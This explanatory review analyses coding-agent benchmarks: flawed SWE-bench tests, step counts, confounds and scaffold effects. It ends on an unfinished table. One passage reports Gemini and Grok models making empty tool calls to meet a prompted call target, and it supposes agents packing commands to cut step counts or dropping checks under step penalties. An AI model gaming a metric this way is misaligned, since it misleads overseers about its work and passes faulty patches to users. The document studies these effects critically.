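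Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that in ten of the 12 tasks, the agent misjudged where the fix belonged or how far it should extend. They call this an architectural reasoning gap and suggest that larger models or more training on code may not be enough to close it. They attribute one of the other two failures to an agent that abandoned a correct fix, and the other to poor knowledge of a typesetting language.

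### A gap in reasoning or a faulty test?

This analysis treats the gold patch as the right answer, but a patch at another level of the code may also solve the reported problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção explain that the agents' patches fail because the tests check behaviour at the level where the human fix works. The patches would also fail if the tests wrongly rejected valid fixes. The larger number of tests doesn't show whether the patches or the tests are at fault, since each extra test can take more skill to pass or add another unstated requirement.

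Published lists of flawed tasks help with only a few of the 12. OpenAI's February 2026 audit names none of them and gives no full list. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) identifies three tasks that all eight agents in its study failed because of faults in the benchmark, but all three are from Astropy.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's issue and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models thought so. On a held-out set of known cases, this method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine.

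One of the two is django-16667, in which a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous number. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failure to wrong control flow. But the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test, so the failure is hard to describe as a gap in architectural reasoning.

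The other, django-13794, is less clear. Django has "lazy" text, which it evaluates only when needed, and a template filter returned nothing when it tried to join ordinary text to it. Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the agent fixed the symptom in the filter rather than the cause in the lazy objects. Aggarwal and Hu object that the issue is only about the filter, while one test adds two lazy whole numbers. A maintainer could well prefer the deeper fix because it prevents the same problem elsewhere, but the narrower one does everything the bug reporter asked for.

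A third task, django-10999, is about negative durations. The agent used the fix suggested in the issue, while the maintainers redesigned the code. This appears to be the task about negative hours and minutes that Brand and Denain judged invalid, although they don't give its number.

There is outside evidence against two of the 12 tasks, and probably a third. The number of flawed tasks may be much higher, because Aggarwal and Hu flagged overly strict tests in 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions resolved. At that rate, about ten of the 12 would have such tests, though the 12 may not be typical of unsolved tasks.

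Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements it considered unstated, and the loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the gold patch. The researchers then reran failed patches from the top 30 submissions. On flagged tasks that no submission had resolved, 545 of the 745 patches they reran (73%) passed. One of these tasks, pylint-4661, is to store data in the folder that a certain standard prescribes, but the original test requires a different folder. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

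Some of those patches may still be wrong. The loosened test for pylint-4661 would also accept a temporary folder, which the issue gives no reason to use. One of the two models that flagged the tests also loosened them, so the loosening is not an independent check on the flagging.

The architectural explanation is more convincing for matplotlib-23476. A fix in the display code has to cover every part that doubles the setting, whereas the human fix works wherever the doubling happens. But the evidence from the 12 tasks doesn't support a general limit on what agents can understand. It would be fairer to run the agents' patches on the problem each issue describes and have engineers who haven't seen the gold patch judge the results.

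### How the mix of tasks changes a score

Strict tests also affect the link between human time estimates and agents' success. Aggarwal and Hu give the average resolution rates of the top 30 submissions on flagged and unflagged tasks, and combining the two gives the rate on all tasks:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Flagged tasks | Rate on flagged | Rate on unflagged | Rate on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
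| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 26 | 41% | 93% | 86% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65 | 32% | 85% | 72% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 26 | 16% | 68% | 38% |

From the shortest tasks to the longest, the rate falls by 48 points on all tasks but by only 25 on unflagged ones. About half of the apparent effect of human time may therefore come from strict tests, which are more common on longer tasks. (It could be less than half if the two models also flagged some tasks that are hard for good reasons.)

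These rates allow a more realistic version of the earlier example, in which two equally good agents had different mixes of tasks. Suppose both agents match the last column exactly. One attempts all 500 tasks and scores 74%. The other attempts a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks in each time category and scores

$$\frac{86 + 72 + 38}{3} \approx 65\%.$$

A researcher can remove this nine-point gap by giving both agents the same weights:

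$$\text{adjusted score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is an agent's resolution rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of some common set of tasks. With the shares in SWE-bench Verified as weights, both agents score 74%.

The adjustment corrects only for differences that the categories capture. If the second agent's benchmark had the same mix of time estimates as SWE-bench Verified but no tasks with overly strict tests, the agent would score about 87%, and weighting by time would leave a 13-point gap between two equally good agents.

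Real comparisons have involved smaller differences in the mix of tasks. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, developers tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. An agent that resolves 75% of 477 tasks has solved about 358, so its score on all 500 could be from 71.6%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 76.2%, if it solved them all. The effect is probably small when tasks are left out because they don't run properly on the tester's machines, as in Epoch AI's own tests. It would be larger if a developer had left out tasks because the agent failed them.

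### What different benchmarks demand

Shayanfar and colleagues compared the changes that five benchmarks require. They ran six models once on each of 2,487 tasks, for a total of 14,922 runs. The models were three sizes of Claude, run in the Claude Code scaffold, and three sizes of Qwen 3.5, run in Qwen Code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Names and descriptions of functions provided |
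|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Resolves a reported issue | No |
| SWE-Gym Lite | 230 | Resolves a reported issue | No |
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Adds a feature that needs new components | Yes |
| FeatBench | 156 | Adds a feature by changing existing functions | No |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Restores working code that the designers removed | For most tasks |

Three axes describe each gold patch. Spread is how widely the changes are distributed across the codebase's files and folders. Novelty is the number of added lines as a share of all added and deleted lines. Centrality combines how many connections the changed modules have to the rest of the codebase, how often developers have recently edited the files, and how large and complex the changed functions are. A two-line patch can have high Centrality if it changes a module that half the codebase depends on.

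Every pair of benchmarks differs on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ on all three, even though both consist mostly of bug fixes. Some of the differences come from how the designers made the tasks. For example, Novelty on FeatureBench is close to 1 because the gold patches restore deleted code, so the high score doesn't mean that the agent has to invent much.

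For all six agents, successful runs are more concentrated than failed runs on tasks with low Spread and low Centrality. Failures are most concentrated in the middle of the Novelty range, where a patch both adds and removes code. These links are all modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results may also partly reflect the mix of tasks. FEA-Bench supplies 56% of the tasks, has the lowest Centrality of the three feature benchmarks, and includes a description of what the agent's functions should look like. If that description made its tasks easier, low Centrality would correlate with success even if Centrality itself had no effect. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't adjust for which benchmark a task came from.

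Like patch size, the three axes are limited because they describe the maintainers' solution. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest agent in the study, resolved 1,083 tasks. Its successful patches were typically larger than the gold patches on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, so the size of the gold patch is not a consistent guide to how much code a task needs. The FeatureBench patches might be smaller because they leave out documentation, or because incomplete work can pass the tests.

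Centrality could still help test the architectural explanation for the 12 never-solved tasks. If those tasks involve more central code than the 25 always-solved ones, even after researchers exclude tasks with overly strict tests, that would support the explanation without relying on anyone's reading of the patches.

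## What the number of steps measures

People also judge coding agents by how many steps they take. Harder tasks tend to lengthen an agent's runs as well as lower its score, so a high step count may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. It can also be a sign that the agent doesn't understand the bug. An agent that does should be able to fix it quickly, while one that doesn't may search the codebase aimlessly until it gives up or runs out of budget.

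There is evidence for this view. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs by three agents, all with models from 2025 or earlier. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons:

| Agent | Benchmark | Steps when successful | Steps when failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 158 | 178 | 12.6% |
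| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | SWE-bench Lite | 61 | 80 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | SWE-bench Lite | 87 | 136 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | SWE-bench Verified | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |

They suggested that stopping long runs early could save computation on attempts that are going to fail anyway.

### Opposite answers from the same runs

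Mehtiyev and Assunção also began by comparing the runs that resolved a task with the runs that failed, for each of 19 agents. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by between 14.0% (OpenHands with GPT-5) and 111.9% (SWE-agent with a model listed as LM-32B). SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet resolves 333 tasks in both studies, and OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolves 265 in both, so the two teams almost certainly analysed some of the same leaderboard submissions, and the second result is not wholly independent confirmation of the first.

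The length of a single run is also a weaker sign of whether it failed than the averages suggest. The study's effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful run by the same agent 59% to 78% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 50% if length were unrelated to success.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then held the task fixed and let the agent vary. On each of the 416 contested tasks, which some agents resolved and others did not, they averaged the lengths of resolved and failed runs separately. Now the resolved runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6, and they were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%). Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result. (The gap is 11% of the shorter figure. The paper's 10% is the gap as a share of the longer one.)

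### How both can be true

A made-up example gives the same pair of results. Two agents attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and each agent always takes the same number of steps on tasks of one type:

| Agent | Tasks | Steps per run | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 easy | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Strong | 100 hard | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Weak | 100 easy | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Weak | 100 hard | 45 | 10 | 90 |

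For the strong agent, the average lengths of successes and failures are

$$\frac{90 \times 30 + 40 \times 60}{130} \approx 39.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 30 + 60 \times 60}{70} \approx 55.7.$$

The weak agent averages 23.6 steps when it succeeds and 37.3 when it fails. Failures are longer for both agents because most come from hard tasks, which take more steps.

Sorting the same 400 runs by task type reverses the result. Successes average more steps than failures on both easy tasks (26 versus 22) and hard tasks (57 versus 51). Within each type, most of the successes come from the strong agent, which takes more steps.

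But the number of steps has no effect on success here. The strong agent takes 60 steps on every hard task, whether or not it solves the task. Comparing one agent's runs across tasks mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, and comparing different agents on the same task mixes it with that of ability, so neither comparison shows whether longer runs help or hurt.

As in the example, all 19 agents in the real data took more steps on tasks that fewer agents resolved, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.57. If abler agents also take more steps on a given task, as they do in the example, that would explain the reversal. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that holding the task constant leaves differences between agents uncontrolled. They conclude that length is an ambiguous signal. Their evidence supports no stronger conclusion, so the reversal doesn't prove that agents should work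 for longer.

A researcher could test whether extra steps help by comparing long and short runs by the same agent on the same task. Mehta's five runs per task allow few useful comparisons, because a model's result on a task rarely varied.

### One step in one study is three in another

The studies count steps differently. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) treat a thought, the action that follows and its result as one unit. Majgaonkar and colleagues count the three as separate steps. By their count, the runs of SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified average about 161 steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção give a median of 56 for what appears to be the same submission, roughly a third as many.

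A fixed multiplier on step counts does no harm when comparing one agent's failures with its own successes, but it matters a great deal when comparing numbers from two papers or applying one scaffold's threshold to another.

The scaffold also affects how much work fits into a step. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that can carry out up to eight reading or searching actions in a single step. They changed one component at a time while keeping the main loop the same, and ran the scaffold with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and with Mistral Medium 3.5.

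One change removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files and left the model with a plain command line. The largest Nemotron-3, with 550 billion parameters, then made larger edits and fewer tool calls. On SWE-bench Verified, the median size of its largest edit in a run rose from 18 lines to 54, it returned to files it had already edited about a third as often, and it made 32% fewer tool calls. It also resolved slightly more tasks. The 120-billion-parameter version took more steps, with the average rising from 77 to 101, and its resolution rate fell slightly. Step counts alone would make one model look quicker and the other slower, when both were adapting to a different set of tools.

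### Limits that make failures long or short

Most scaffolds limit the length of a run. Bouzenia and Pradel give limits of 40 cycles for RepairAgent, an agent that fixes Java bugs, and 100 for OpenHands. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, the longest successful and the longest failed OpenHands runs have 295 to 297 steps on both benchmarks. A limit of 100 cycles would produce that pattern if each cycle counts as about three steps.

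If unfinished runs count as failures, a step limit alone can link longer runs to failure. Suppose 100 runs need 20 steps and another 100 need 120, and 60% of each group would succeed without a limit. Successes and failures would both average 70 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, all the long runs fail at step 100, so successes average 20 steps and failures about 77, even though the agent hasn't changed.

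A few very long runs can distort an agent's average step count. In Mehta's experiment, which limited runs to 250 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted a patch on five of the 50 tasks, and its runs on four of those tasks went past 245 steps. If all 20 runs on those four tasks reached the limit, they raised the model's average from about 64 steps to 78.5.

A different kind of limit, the context window, makes failed runs short. It is the amount of text a language model can take in at once, and a long run's history eventually exceeds it. Fan and colleagues tested what happens when the scaffold does nothing to prevent this. With a window of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an average of 78.7% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed the window and failed. The median run lasted only 20 to 30 steps, depending on the model, and few runs reached the stage of checking a fix.

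When the scaffold shortened or summarised old history, the median step counts rose to between about 50 and 180, and resolution rates rose by an average of 35.7 points. This is good evidence that more steps can help, because the researchers changed the scaffold while keeping the models and tasks the same. This evidence applies to runs that would otherwise stop partway through. With a 128,000-token window, where few runs overflowed, the gain was only 2.7 points.

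### A change that shortens one agent's runs and lengthens another's

Fan and colleagues also removed the scaffold's planning component. With planning on, the scaffold tells the model to keep a written plan, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current version at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, the effect of removing all this depended on the model:

| Model | Median steps, with → without planning | Resolution rate | Cost per task |
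|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 40 → 5 | 25.2% → 13.6% | $0.09 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 74 → 108 | 65.8% → 67.8% | $2.33 → $3.31 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 53 → 68 | 68.6% → 69.0% | $3.14 → $4.65 |

The smallest model mostly gave up. Without a plan, 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% with one. The two stronger models kept going for longer, and most of the additional steps went on checking a fix they had already made. (A language model labelled the steps by type, so the breakdown is approximate.)

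The median number of steps fell by 35 for Nemotron-3 30B and rose by 34 for Nemotron-3 550B. The smaller model lost nearly half of its solved tasks, a statistically significant drop, while the larger one's score hardly changed. Each model attempted each task only once in each setting, so a small real change in the stronger models' scores could have gone unnoticed. But the size and direction of a change in step count don't show whether an agent got better or worse, because that depends on which steps the agent added or dropped.

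### Short runs as a warning sign

Run lengths vary widely even when every model uses the same scaffold. Among Mehta's four models, which shared a scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run, Llama 4 Maverick 28.6, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 53.3 and Gemini 78.5. The models ranked in a different order by resolution rate.

Run lengths also varied when a model repeated a task. The standard deviation over five runs was typically 18% of the mean for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 45% for Gemini and 58% for Llama 4. A model with steady run lengths can still be unpredictable, because it can do different things in the same number of steps. Across 200 combinations of model and task, variation in step count had a correlation of only 0.14 with variation in the commands the agent ran, and no positive correlation with variation in its patches. Claude's patches were the least similar of the four models', even though its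 run lengths varied least.

The one link Mehta found between run length and outcome goes against the advice to stop long runs. Silent failures (five submissions and no success) were more common where the average run was short (correlation −0.26). Mehta suggests that a model that settles on a wrong interpretation early will produce a short, confident and wrong run, and recommends flagging short runs.

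That may happen in some cases, such as the Astropy task that GPT-5 misread in seven steps. But the correlation pools four very different models. Llama 4 and GPT-5 have the shortest runs and the most silent failures, while Claude and Gemini have the longest runs and the fewest. Even if length and silent failure were unrelated within each model, the differences between models would still produce a correlation between −0.21 and −0.26, assuming that average run length varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 to 35 steps.

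Those standard deviations are guesses, though Gemini's runs at the 250-step limit make them plausible. A separate correlation for each model would show whether the pooled figure reflects a real relationship. Even if it does, a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in silent failure, too little to predict such failures reliably.

### Does the make-up of a run do better?

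If the number of steps says little, the kinds of steps might say more. Mehtiyev and Assunção sorted every step into one of 13 types, based on both the agent's action and the environment's response, so that a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error count as different types. Three measures correlated with resolution rates across their 19 agents:

- how late the agent makes its first edit (+0.68);
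- how much of its first ten steps it spends editing (−0.78);
- how much of the whole run it spends on validation, such as running tests (+0.50).

Two runs on the same Astropy task each took 32 steps but went differently. An agent using the model Kimi K2 read through the code, tried several fixes that failed, and eventually got a test to pass. SWE-agent with GPT-4 edited the code on the first step, then repeatedly made edits and hit runtime errors without making progress.

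Each of these correlations rests on only 19 data points, so they are less certain than they look. For the validation correlation, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.78. The data points also aren't fully independent, because 12 of the 19 agents use SWE-agent or OpenHands. The two measures of early editing are nearly the same, since an agent that edits late makes few edits in its first ten steps.

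Model generation is a bigger problem. Claude 3 Opus edits immediately and resolves 15.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 waits, on average, until step 9.4 and resolves about 79%. The newer model differs from the older one in almost everything that affects coding, and patience before editing may be a by-product of those differences rather than a cause of success. The four lowest scores all belong to SWE-agent with older models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). There is also a striking exception to the pattern for validation. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code spends 0.1% of its steps on validation and still resolves 78.5% of the tasks. (Stronger tests later rejected many of that agent's passing patches, so its lack of checking may have had a cost that the benchmark missed.)

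Mehtiyev and Assunção propose using the opening steps to detect runs that are likely to fail before they consume much computation, but another of their findings makes this less promising. In the six agents they examined for this, when an agent started editing hardly depended on the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus edited at once on both small and large tasks, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited about 9.5 steps on both. A monitor that flags early editing would therefore flag nearly all of Claude 3 Opus's runs and hardly any of OpenHands's. It would identify the weaker agent, which the resolution rate already does, but not which of an agent's runs are likely to fail. A proper test would compare one agent's successes and failures on tasks of similar difficulty.

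A more direct approach is to change an agent's behaviour and see what happens to its score. Mehta tried two prompts that intervene before the first edit. One tells the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for a fix. The other tells it to write and run a small failing test. Each test of a prompt used 250 runs on the same 50 tasks:

| Model and prompt | Mean steps | Resolution rate |
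|---|---|---|
| Claude, no extra prompt | 53.3 | 65.2% |
| Claude, state the plan first | 50.3 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, no extra prompt | 10.5 | 44.4% |
| GPT-5, state the plan first | 11.7 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5, write a failing test first | 17.2 | 44.0% |

The failing-test prompt pushes GPT-5 towards testing more and editing later, as the better agents in the other study do. Its runs became 64% longer and its resolution rate didn't improve, though the number of tasks with silent failures fell from 19 to 16.

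Mehta reports that this prompt helped on some projects and hurt on others, with changes from +6 points on Django to −10 on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. But each project has only ten tasks, so a single task that went from always passing to always failing would account for the whole 10-point drop. These differences may therefore mean very little.

The experiment suggests that the correlations across agents overstate what a developer would gain by prompting for the same behaviour. It doesn't show that careful preparation is useless, because with 50 tasks it could have missed a gain of a few points, and an agent can write a superficial plan or a test that reproduces its own misunderstanding.

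Repeated commands are more useful than run length for detecting that an agent is stuck. Mehta flagged runs in which any sequence of three commands occurred at least three times. This rule caught all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted anything and raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. Flagging runs of more than 245 steps caught four of the five, but stopping a run that late saves very few steps when the limit is 250. Neither rule detects a wrong solution from an agent that finishes without getting stuck.

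### Different routes to the same score

Comparing newer models is a better test of whether one style of working is superior, because several now score nearly the same. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) collected about 154,000 runs from 38 models for *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, using a single scaffold with small adjustments for each model family.

To follow a run's progress, they measured how far the code was from a known solution at each point. For each task, they gathered patches that had passed the tests, mostly from their own runs, and used the gold patch where no run had succeeded. Let $d(t)$ be the set of lines that the agent has added or removed by time $t$, and let $P$ be the set of lines that a known solution adds or removes. The distance is

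$$D(t) = 1 - \max_P \frac{|d(t) \cap P|}{|P|}.$$

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced every changed line of some known solution. Backtracking is the amount of progress that the agent has made and then lost:

$$B(t) = D(t) - \min_{s \le t} D(s).$$

Suppose a fix changes eight lines. An agent that has four of them right is at a distance of 0.5. If it then undoes all four, the distance returns to 1 and its backtracking is 0.5.

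Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified, but they work differently. Claude writes some throwaway tests early and spends much of the second half of the run on the project's own tests. Gemini relies on throwaway tests for almost the whole run and uses the project's tests only near the end. Gemini's average backtracking also peaks about three times as high, at 0.047 compared with 0.014.

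On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also have equal scores, and neither backtracks much. GPT-5.6 Sol typically covers half the distance to a solution in the first 41% of its run. Grok 4.7 takes 69% of its run to get that far, and it makes almost no visible progress for most of that time. Stopping Grok 4.7 halfway through a run for lack of progress would end many runs that would have succeeded.

Backtracking isn't necessarily a fault, either. In one run that Gupta and colleagues traced, Gemini deliberately reverted its fix. This uncovered a second bug, and Gemini then resolved the task.

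These measures are better at describing how an agent works than at predicting whether it will succeed. The known solutions include the patch from nearly every successful run, so a successful run ends at a distance of zero or close to it largely because of how the distance is defined. A correct fix that looks unlike all the known ones would seem far from a solution until it passed. The distance also ignores any extra lines, including harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the comparison, labelled the steps in these runs. Still, the equal scores make it hard to argue that a single pattern of reading, editing and testing marks a good agent.

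### When a step count is useful

Steps take time and money, so the most natural use of a step count is as a measure of efficiency. Even that fails when the models differ, as Mehta's figures show once the average steps and costs are divided by the resolution rate:

| Model | Steps per run | Cost per run | Steps per resolved task | Cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | $0.62 | 24 | $1.40 |
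| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | $0.34 | 159 | $1.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.3 | $3.26 | 82 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | $3.56 | 157 | $7.10 |

Llama 4 and Gemini need about the same number of steps for each task they resolve, but Gemini costs nearly four times as much. The bill is usually available and is a better measure of cost than the number of steps.

Step counts are more informative when the model, tasks and counting method stay the same and success rates are similar. The planning experiment with Nemotron-3 550B roughly meets these conditions. Without planning, the model took about 32% more steps on average and cost 42% more, with no clear gain in resolved tasks. The cost rose faster than the step count because a model processes the run's history again at every step, and that history is longer in longer runs. In this case, the difference in step counts points to a real saving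 from planning and helps explain it.

Comparing step counts is fairer on the tasks that both agents solved than on all of each agent's successful runs, because a stronger agent's successes include more hard tasks. In the made-up example, the strong agent's successful runs are 66% longer than the weak agent's (39.2 steps against 23.6), but on an equal mix of easy and hard tasks its runs are only 38% longer (45 against 32.5).

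### What a reward for fewer steps could damage

A company that wants cheaper agents might stop long runs, or train its model to take fewer steps. Stopping long runs lowers the resolution rate most where an agent needs many steps to succeed. With a limit of 50 steps in the made-up example, the strong agent would fail all 40 hard tasks it now solves, and its resolution rate would fall from 65% to 45%. The weak agent never takes more than 45 steps, so it would stay at 35%. The limit would remove two thirds of the gap between them and cut the strong agent's steps by only 11%.

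Impossible tasks also don't stand out clearly by the length of their runs. The 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved are 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and Mehtiyev and Assunção report that runs on them used 12.4% of the computation. On average, a run on one of these tasks therefore used only about 13% more computation than a run on the whole benchmark's tasks. A limit low enough to save much of that computation would also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

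Penalizing steps during training can teach a model to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a resolved task and subtracts 0.003 for every step. If the weak agent has a 10% chance of success on a hard task and needs 45 steps, its expected reward for trying is $0.10 - 0.135 = -0.035$, so it would do better to give up at once. That might be sensible if the developer had chosen the penalty to match the real value of a fix and cost of a step, but if the number was arbitrary, the model learns to abandon difficult work for no good reason. A penalty may also be unnecessary, since runs on DeepSWE became shorter in the Surge AI study even though the reward for codebase tasks depended only on tests.

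An agent can also meet a target for steps without making the change in behavior the developer intended. Gupta and colleagues put instructions such as "make 50+ tool calls" in their prompts to make models check the code more often instead of reasoning at length. This worked with Claude models, but Gemini and Grok models frequently made empty tool calls until they reached the number. If the target is fewer steps, an agent can pack several commands into one step, which lowers the count without reducing the work.

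If the model does cut real work, checking is an obvious thing to cut, because it comes after the patch is written. Planning removed some checks, which Fan and colleagues call redundant because resolution rates barely changed without them. But resolution rates miss the faults that weak tests let through. An agent could stop looking for those faults and keep its score while its users received more broken patches.

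## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

Changing the scaffold can change whether a run succeeds and how long it takes, yet people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking of models. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main reason an agent succeeds. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among leading models the scaffold, or harness, often matters more. Both teams tested agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

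### Scaffold decisions that enter a score

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold's work into six parts: showing the model its environment, managing its context, running the main loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking results. Within that work, four kinds of decision have an obvious effect on a score:

- Context: how much of the run's history the model sees. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a small window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 43 tasks when the scaffold supplied the full history, and 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool outputs and intervened in repeated or stalled work.
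- Tools: whether the model gets separate commands for reading, searching and editing files, or only a command line.
- Retries: what happens when the agent repeats itself or a command fails. The scaffold that Fan and colleagues built sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical calls that fail.
- Stopping: when the scaffold ends a run. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three scaffolds with a 15-minute limit per task. Two of them also stopped after 40 turns, while the third had no limit on turns.

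Some scaffolds leave the model very few decisions. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight coding agents, includes Agentless, which finds the fault, repairs it and checks the patch in fixed stages. The model produces the output of each stage but can't run commands of its own.

### When the better model depends on the scaffold

Fan and colleagues ran two strong models on SWE-bench Verified, once with their full set of tools and once with only a command line:

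| Model | Full tools | Command line only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| Average | 67.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

Nemotron scores 10.6 points higher than Mistral on average across the scaffolds (the main effect of the model), and full tools raise the score by 9.8 points on average across the two models (the main effect of the scaffold). The two factors also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Taking away the tools lowers Mistral's score by 23.2 points and raises Nemotron's by 3.6, so the scaffold's effect differs by 26.8 points between the models.

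With an interaction this large, the main effects are a poor basis for predicting how any particular agent will score. Nemotron was 10.6 points better on average, yet it scored lower than Mistral with full tools. Mistral's lead there is only 14 tasks out of 500, from one run per task, so it could be due to chance, but Nemotron's 24-point lead with the command line is too large for that.

The trajectories help explain Mistral's drop. With only a command line, 32.8% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% with full tools. The drop also depends on the type of task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the work is done at a command line anyway, Mistral scored 43.8% without the extra tools and 37.1% with them.

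Interactions between models and scaffolds also limit how well a statistical model can separate their contributions. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues note, Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into independent model and scaffold parts. If the two parts add up, a model that is better than another in one scaffold must be better in every scaffold. That may be a fair approximation across a wide range of agents, but it would miss what happened to Mistral.

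### The case for the model

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the resolution rates of six models running in SWE-agent ranged from 15.1% to 66.6%, a spread of 51.5 points. The spread across six models in OpenHands was 31.5 points. Changing the scaffold around a single model made less difference, and that difference seemed to shrink with each generation of Claude, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that a stronger model is likely to improve results more than a new scaffold.

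Their own table weakens the trend. Four models appear alone in more than one scaffold:

| Model | Resolution rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent 33.6%, OpenHands 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent 66.6%, OpenHands 70.4%, EPAM-AI 76.8% | 10.2 |
| Kimi K2 | CodeSweep 53.4%, OpenHands 65.4% | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands 78.3%, Sonar 79.2% | 0.9 |

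The 3.8-point gap for Claude 4 Sonnet leaves out EPAM-AI's scaffold, and including it widens the gap to 10.2 points. The 0.9-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is between OpenHands and Sonar, whereas the other two gaps are between OpenHands and SWE-agent. The dataset has no run of Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent, so the gap between OpenHands and SWE-agent might have been larger for that model.

Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as scores rise, because fewer failures remain. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from SWE-agent to OpenHands removed 29% of its failures, and moving Claude 4 Sonnet from SWE-agent to EPAM-AI's scaffold removed 31%. The models were moved to different scaffolds, but the scaffold's effect doesn't seem to have faded with the newer model.

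The scaffold may not account for all of the 19.4 points. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that the runs took place at different times and may have used different versions of a company's service. Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, and the table doesn't show which version each agent used.

The 51.5-point range depends heavily on which models people submitted. It runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out more than a year later. Among GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all in SWE-agent, the range is 11 points, less than the apparent gain from moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenHands.

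Mehtiyev and Assunção have another argument, based on which tasks the agents resolve. Two agents agree on a task if both resolve it or both fail. Agents with the same model but different scaffolds agreed on 71% to 93% of tasks, while agents with the same scaffold but different models agreed on 47% to 88%. However, two agents that each resolve 80% of tasks will agree often even if their successes have nothing to do with each other. If their resolution rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

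$$e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is $\kappa = (o-e)/(1-e)$, where $o$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when $o = e$ and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Pairs of agents | Observed | Chance | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
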